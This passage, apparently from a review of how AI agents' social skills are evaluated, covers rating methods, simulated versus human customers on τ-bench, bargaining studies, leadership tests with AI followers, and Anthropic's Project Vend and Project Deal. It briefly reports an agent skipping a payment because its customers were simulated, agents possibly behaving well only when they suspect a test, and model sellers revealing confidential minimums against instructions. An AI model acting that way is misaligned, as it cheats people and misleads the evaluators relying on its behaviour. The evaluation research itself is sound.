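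Ratings also change with the pool of players. If a second scissors player joins the three agents, rock wins two of its three matches and paper wins only one. Rock then gets the highest rating and paper the lowest, though nobody has changed how they play. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that copies of an agent can distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. This problem matters for language models because developers often release several versions that behave alike.

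The method of calculating ratings can also change the ranking. In chess, Elo ratings change after every game, so the final numbers depend partly on the order of play. Shoresh and colleagues instead fit all the ratings to all the results at once, as do He and colleagues. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) compared ranking methods on ordinary AI tests. On one large collection, the correlation with the reference ranking was 0.35 for Elo and 0.88 for a Plackett-Luce model.

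One way to give ratings a fixed reference point is to include a player that never changes. The one used by He and colleagues chooses legal moves at random, but they warn that even its results depend on the other players. Without such a player, ratings from separate tests can hardly be compared. For example, GPT-OSS-120B came third in Shoresh and colleagues' games with a rating of 1523, but first among SocialGrid's crew members with 1441.

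## Whether simulated results carry over to people

Ratings compare how agents perform with partners the tester chose, and most of those partners are language models. Someone who wants an agent to serve customers or lead a team needs to know whether it would score similarly with people. Researchers can check by running the same task once with simulated partners and once with people.

### Simulated customers

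τ-bench (the first letter is a Greek tau) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. A customer contacts an airline or an online shop, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to look things up in a database, follow the company's policies and make the right changes. An automatic check then compares the final database with the correct one. A language model normally plays the customer.

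In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) paid 451 people to play the customer in the test's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, and 77.8% with the easiest of them. The table shows how one simulated customer differed from people.

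| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tend to give their full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent never has to ask, whereas a person might start by asking for help with a return "under Sarah". When something goes wrong, people complain that the situation is ridiculous, while simulated customers politely try something else.

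To compare two rates, Zhou and colleagues divide twice the smaller one by their sum:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate ÷ (smaller rate + larger rate)

GPT-4o's similarity to people in politeness is about 48 (100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3). An index from 0 to 100 combines such figures with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the customer rated it. On this index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably more lifelike, since GPT-5.1 scored slightly below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Instructions based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some respects, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

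Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the retail half of the same test, with GPT-4o as the agent. Replacing one simulated customer with another raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two equally skilled agents could therefore score about nine points apart if their developers used different simulators.

Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences between real customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older AAVE group had only 22 members. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

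### How much of the gap is real

Some of the human failures come from the way both studies worked. Participants were acting out somebody else's order and could forget or misread part of it. Real customers also forget things, but they have no instructions to misread. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulators.

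The automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study also often disagreed with people, who considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A language-model judge would not have solved this, because GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task but rated the agent's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the length of the scale.

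Chance also explains part of one result from Seshadri and colleagues, who sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. Chance is a poorer explanation for the result on tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of the five runs. It succeeded with only 39.0% of people on those tasks, but its average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so more simulated runs would more likely have raised the simulated success rate of 60% than lowered it. However, each group contained only three tasks.

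Neither study shows whether simulated customers change how agents rank, which is what matters most to someone choosing between them. Each study used only one agent in its human trials, so the results show only that simulated customers change an agent's score. The ranking would stay the same if every agent gained 14 points from polite, well-organized customers, but it might change if agents that handle anger badly gained more than the rest.

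Simulated partners can also make a task harder. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 succeeded far more often with people than with a scripted target when it had to find out what the other party knew and wanted.

### The same gains from different bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an average can hide the fact that AI agents are a poor substitute for people. In the study's game, three players trade colored chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other color. Players take turns proposing trades, which the other two can accept or refuse. The researchers paid 216 people according to what they gained, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of specially written programs.

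A language model can achieve gains similar to people's without trading like them, so the gains alone don't show whether it is a good substitute for a person. With three colors of chips, people captured 59% of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. But people typically offered about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and the other models in their group usually accepted.

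The specially written programs captured the most, 74–80% depending on the number of colors. They made greedy proposals that the other players often refused. A greedy agent might do even better among partners as generous as GPT-4o and much worse among people who expect a fair trade. Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups, so they could not test this.

The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) were similarly soft negotiators. People who negotiated a price settled at $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they played. Some model sellers revealed that minimum early, against their instructions. These models are small and old, but in any test where a model plays the seller, a buyer's high score may only measure how easily that seller gives in.

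### Believable characters in an unrealistic world

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that more lifelike partners are not enough to make simulated results carry over to people. They write for researchers who use populations of language-model agents to predict how people will behave, for example how a rumor will spread or how voters will react to a policy.

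They first claim that a model can sound like a person without making decisions like one. For example, it can speak convincingly as a nurse but respond to a pay cut or a threat in ways that no nurse would. They also claim that much of social life happens outside conversation. Rules, prices, deadlines and the order in which a website displays posts all affect what people do, but many simulations describe these only in the agents' instructions or leave them out.

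Li and Tao warn that a simulation's starting assumptions can dominate its result, such as when testers confuse information that exists with information that people are aware of. Suppose the council changes the day it empties the three flatmates' bins. If a tester writes the new day into every agent's instructions, all the agents know about the change from the start. In a real flat, Carla might leave the council's letter unopened and carry on as before.

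They recommend that designers specify, outside the agents' instructions, what each agent can see, when it can act, how the world changes and what the agent gains or loses by each action. Researchers can then change one of these at a time and check whether their conclusion holds across repeated runs and reworded instructions.

One reply to Li and Tao is that the main obstacle is the individual agent, that realistic societies will emerge once models behave enough like people, and that models already reproduce many survey answers. Li and Tao respond that an accurate agent in an unrealistic world still produces unrealistic results. Even a perfect copy of Carla would take out the bins on the right day if the software showed her a letter that the real Carla never opened.

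The survey evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a model that produces significant results for almost every effect tested will reproduce most of the real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

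Another reply is that explicit rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations, with language models only describing outcomes that the rules determine. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but answer that without explicit rules, the assumptions end up in the wording of instructions and the order of turns, where nobody can check them. This answer is persuasive because the software error in Cleanup, which made an agent's usefulness depend on its number, went unnoticed for years.

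Li and Tao present an argument but no experiment of their own. Their argument applies less strongly to testing than to forecasting, because a forecaster needs a simulated town to behave as the real one would, while a tester only needs partners who demand the same skill that people do. For example, the Melting Pot partner that guarded one door of an orchard could be used to test trust even though it didn't understand trust.

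### Leading people and leading AI agents

The best evidence that artificial partners can do this comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), in which 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers. GPT-4o played all the AI followers. About half the leaders started with human teams and the rest with AI teams.

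The teams solved puzzles like the evacuation problem described earlier, in which no member has all the facts. In one puzzle, the team must work out what kind of fish it has found and which virus has infected the fish. The leader can talk to every follower, but the followers can talk only to the leader. The leader then divides 100 points among five possible answers. If the clues rule out three of them, the leader should give 50 points to each of the other two. The researchers assigned followers to leaders at random to isolate each leader's contribution, as in Weidmann and Deming's earlier study of team players.

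Leaders mattered a great deal. Those one standard deviation above average gave the best possible answer 53% of the time, and those equally far below average did so 10% of the time. People who led human teams well also tended to lead AI teams well, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two scores. Six puzzles of each kind give a noisy score, and noise makes any correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians correct for this with a standard formula:

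corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise. Corrected for reliability, the correlation between the two tests was 0.81, with a 95% range from 0.72 to 0.88. This corrected figure is the right one for judging whether the tests measure the same thing. An employer who wants to predict how one applicant will lead people has only the noisy score, and should expect the weaker, uncorrected correlation of 0.67.

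Some of the agreement comes from leaders' skill at puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues therefore controlled for leaders' typing speed, scores on an abstract reasoning test and performance on similar puzzles solved alone. The correlation fell to 0.52, or 0.69 after correction. In both tests, better leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and said "we" more often.

Warmth was the main exception. Leaders who used more positive language did clearly better with people, but with AI followers the relationship was about half as strong and not reliably different from zero. Skill at reading emotions in faces was related to success in both tests, slightly more strongly with people. Some leaders also said that good human followers were better than AI followers at picking out the important facts and sometimes suggested how to approach the puzzle.

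This is strong evidence that a simulated team can replace a real one when testing people on a task of this kind. It also fits Li and Tao's argument. Ordinary GPT-4o followers were good enough in a setting where the researchers had specified who knew what, who could talk to whom and how to score the answer, and had kept these the same for both kinds of team. The followers had no reason to lie, bargain or refuse, so a model's excessive agreeableness did little harm. The result is much weaker evidence about simulations of selling a car to someone who wants to pay less.

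### When the leader is an AI system

The study does not show whether the same test would work for AI leaders. A person brings much the same habits to leading people and AI agents, but an AI leader might have habits that work only with other models. For example, it might ask for every clue in one long message, which GPT-4o would answer in full and a busy person might not. If GPT-4o were the leader, it would also be leading copies of itself, which can share conventions that people don't know.

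AI systems' scores may also differ for other reasons than people's scores do. Human leaders who learn more from AI followers also learn more from people, perhaps because curiosity and tact help with both. Language models' scores with AI followers might differ mostly because some models keep track of long conversations better than others, while their scores with people might depend on patience or tone.

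The direct test is to have many AI systems lead both human and AI teams, then compare the two rankings, but finding enough systems is difficult. Weidmann and colleagues had 249 leaders, enough to estimate the correlation quite precisely. If only ten models were tested, an observed correlation of 0.81 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.95. Successive versions from one developer would add less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they resemble one another.

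### Agents in real shops and markets

Field trials are more realistic, but they rarely include a matched simulation. The closest pair is a simulated vending-machine business and a real shop. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created the simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs the business. Anthropic describes the shop, in its San Francisco office, as the logical next step for finding out how the simulated research translates to the physical world.

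A version of Claude named Claudius ran the shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it lost money, and mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Polite, cooperative simulated customers would probably not have exposed this weakness. In the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss named Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder, discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed.

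Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a revised simulation that draws on the real shops and adds difficulties such as hostile suppliers. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. However, a hostile supplier poses a different challenge from a friendly colleague who tries, for fun, to buy a metal cube for less than it cost the shop.

An agent may also behave differently because it knows its world is simulated. According to Andon Labs slides in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 cited the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason to skip a payment. This does not show whether the agent would cheat a real customer. An agent could just as easily behave well because it suspects a test, leading testers to overestimate how well it would treat real people.

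Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real belongings for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained with each other without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, with one receiving a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

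Anthropic ran the market four times and kept the deals from only one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In two other runs, the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented some people. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. This agrees with Bergemann and colleagues' simulated negotiations, where the choice of model also greatly affected the terms.

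People hardly noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They rated the deals as equally fair. User satisfaction would therefore have been a poor measure of these agents' bargaining skill, and the difference in skill could be seen in the repeated runs but not in the single real market.

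The trial does not show how agents bargain with people, because every negotiator was a version of Claude. The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues. The tungsten cube episode is better evidence of how agents deal with people, but it comes from one shop with unusually playful customers.

### Simulation and its alternatives

Each way of testing an agent's social skills is weak where another is strong.

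| | Cost | Risk | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | Low | Very low | High | Depends on the co-players and the world |
| **Trials with people** | High | Low if the stakes are small | Fairly high | Good, but lower when people act out a part |
| **Monitoring deployed agents** | Low per conversation | High, because users bear the failures | Low | Highest |
| **Written tests and a few live trials** | Fairly low | Low | High for the written part | Good only for the skills tried live |

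In a rare direct comparison of costs, the leadership study found that testing one leader cost $114 with human followers and $23 with AI followers. The human version also needed two researchers to supervise it and many people to be available at the same time. When the leader is also an AI system, there are no participants to pay, so the advantage of simulation should be even larger.

Trials with people get expensive quickly when agents are close in ability. A tester needs about 350 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds with 60% of people and one that succeeds with 70%. Medical schools face a similar problem. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) explains that actors who play patients give students very realistic practice but take time and money to recruit and train, while patients played by language models are cheap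 but sometimes inconsistent or medically wrong. Actors may suit a tester who needs human reactions but also wants each agent to face a similar situation.

Of these methods, only monitoring shows how an agent behaves with people who have their own reasons for being there. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines whose AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the original office trial had led to AI-run stores and cafes by mid-2026. But each agent meets different customers, so the agent with the more profitable shop is not necessarily the better shopkeeper. Testers also learn that an agent has deceived someone only after the harm has happened.

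Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, describes turning the histories of such businesses into repeatable tests. This improves control because every agent starts from the same real situation. However, once an agent does something the original agent did not, the recorded customers can no longer respond. The test then either becomes a fixed transcript or needs simulated customers to continue.

Written tests can screen many agents cheaply, but live trials should cover the skills that written tests predict poorly, such as dividing resources in SocialGym. A tester who can afford only fifty live trials should therefore use most of them to test bargaining.

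Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing with both simulated users and people. Testers would use simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then have people complete a smaller set that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. They would report whether the agents ranked the same with people as with simulated users, information the customer-service studies lack.

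A small human trial can also correct the scores from a large simulated one. Hullman and colleagues favor this over assuming that simulated people are accurate enough once they have matched real people on some other task. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + (score with people − simulated score) on the shared tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 of these, chosen at random, it succeeds 77% of the time with the simulator and 63% with people. The simulator overstates the agent's success rate on those 100 tasks by 14 points, so subtracting 14 from 78 gives a corrected score of 64%.

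This correction works only if the participants resemble the agent's future users. A correction based on young speakers of Standard American English would have been misleading for older speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator must also fail on roughly the same tasks as people. If its failures are unrelated to theirs, the corrected score can be less precise than a score from the 100 human trials alone. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), on the use of AI agents in negotiation research, points to a method for calculating the most cost-effective mix of human and simulated observations. The calculation needs an estimate of how closely the two agree, so the tester has to run some trials with people before deciding how many more to run.
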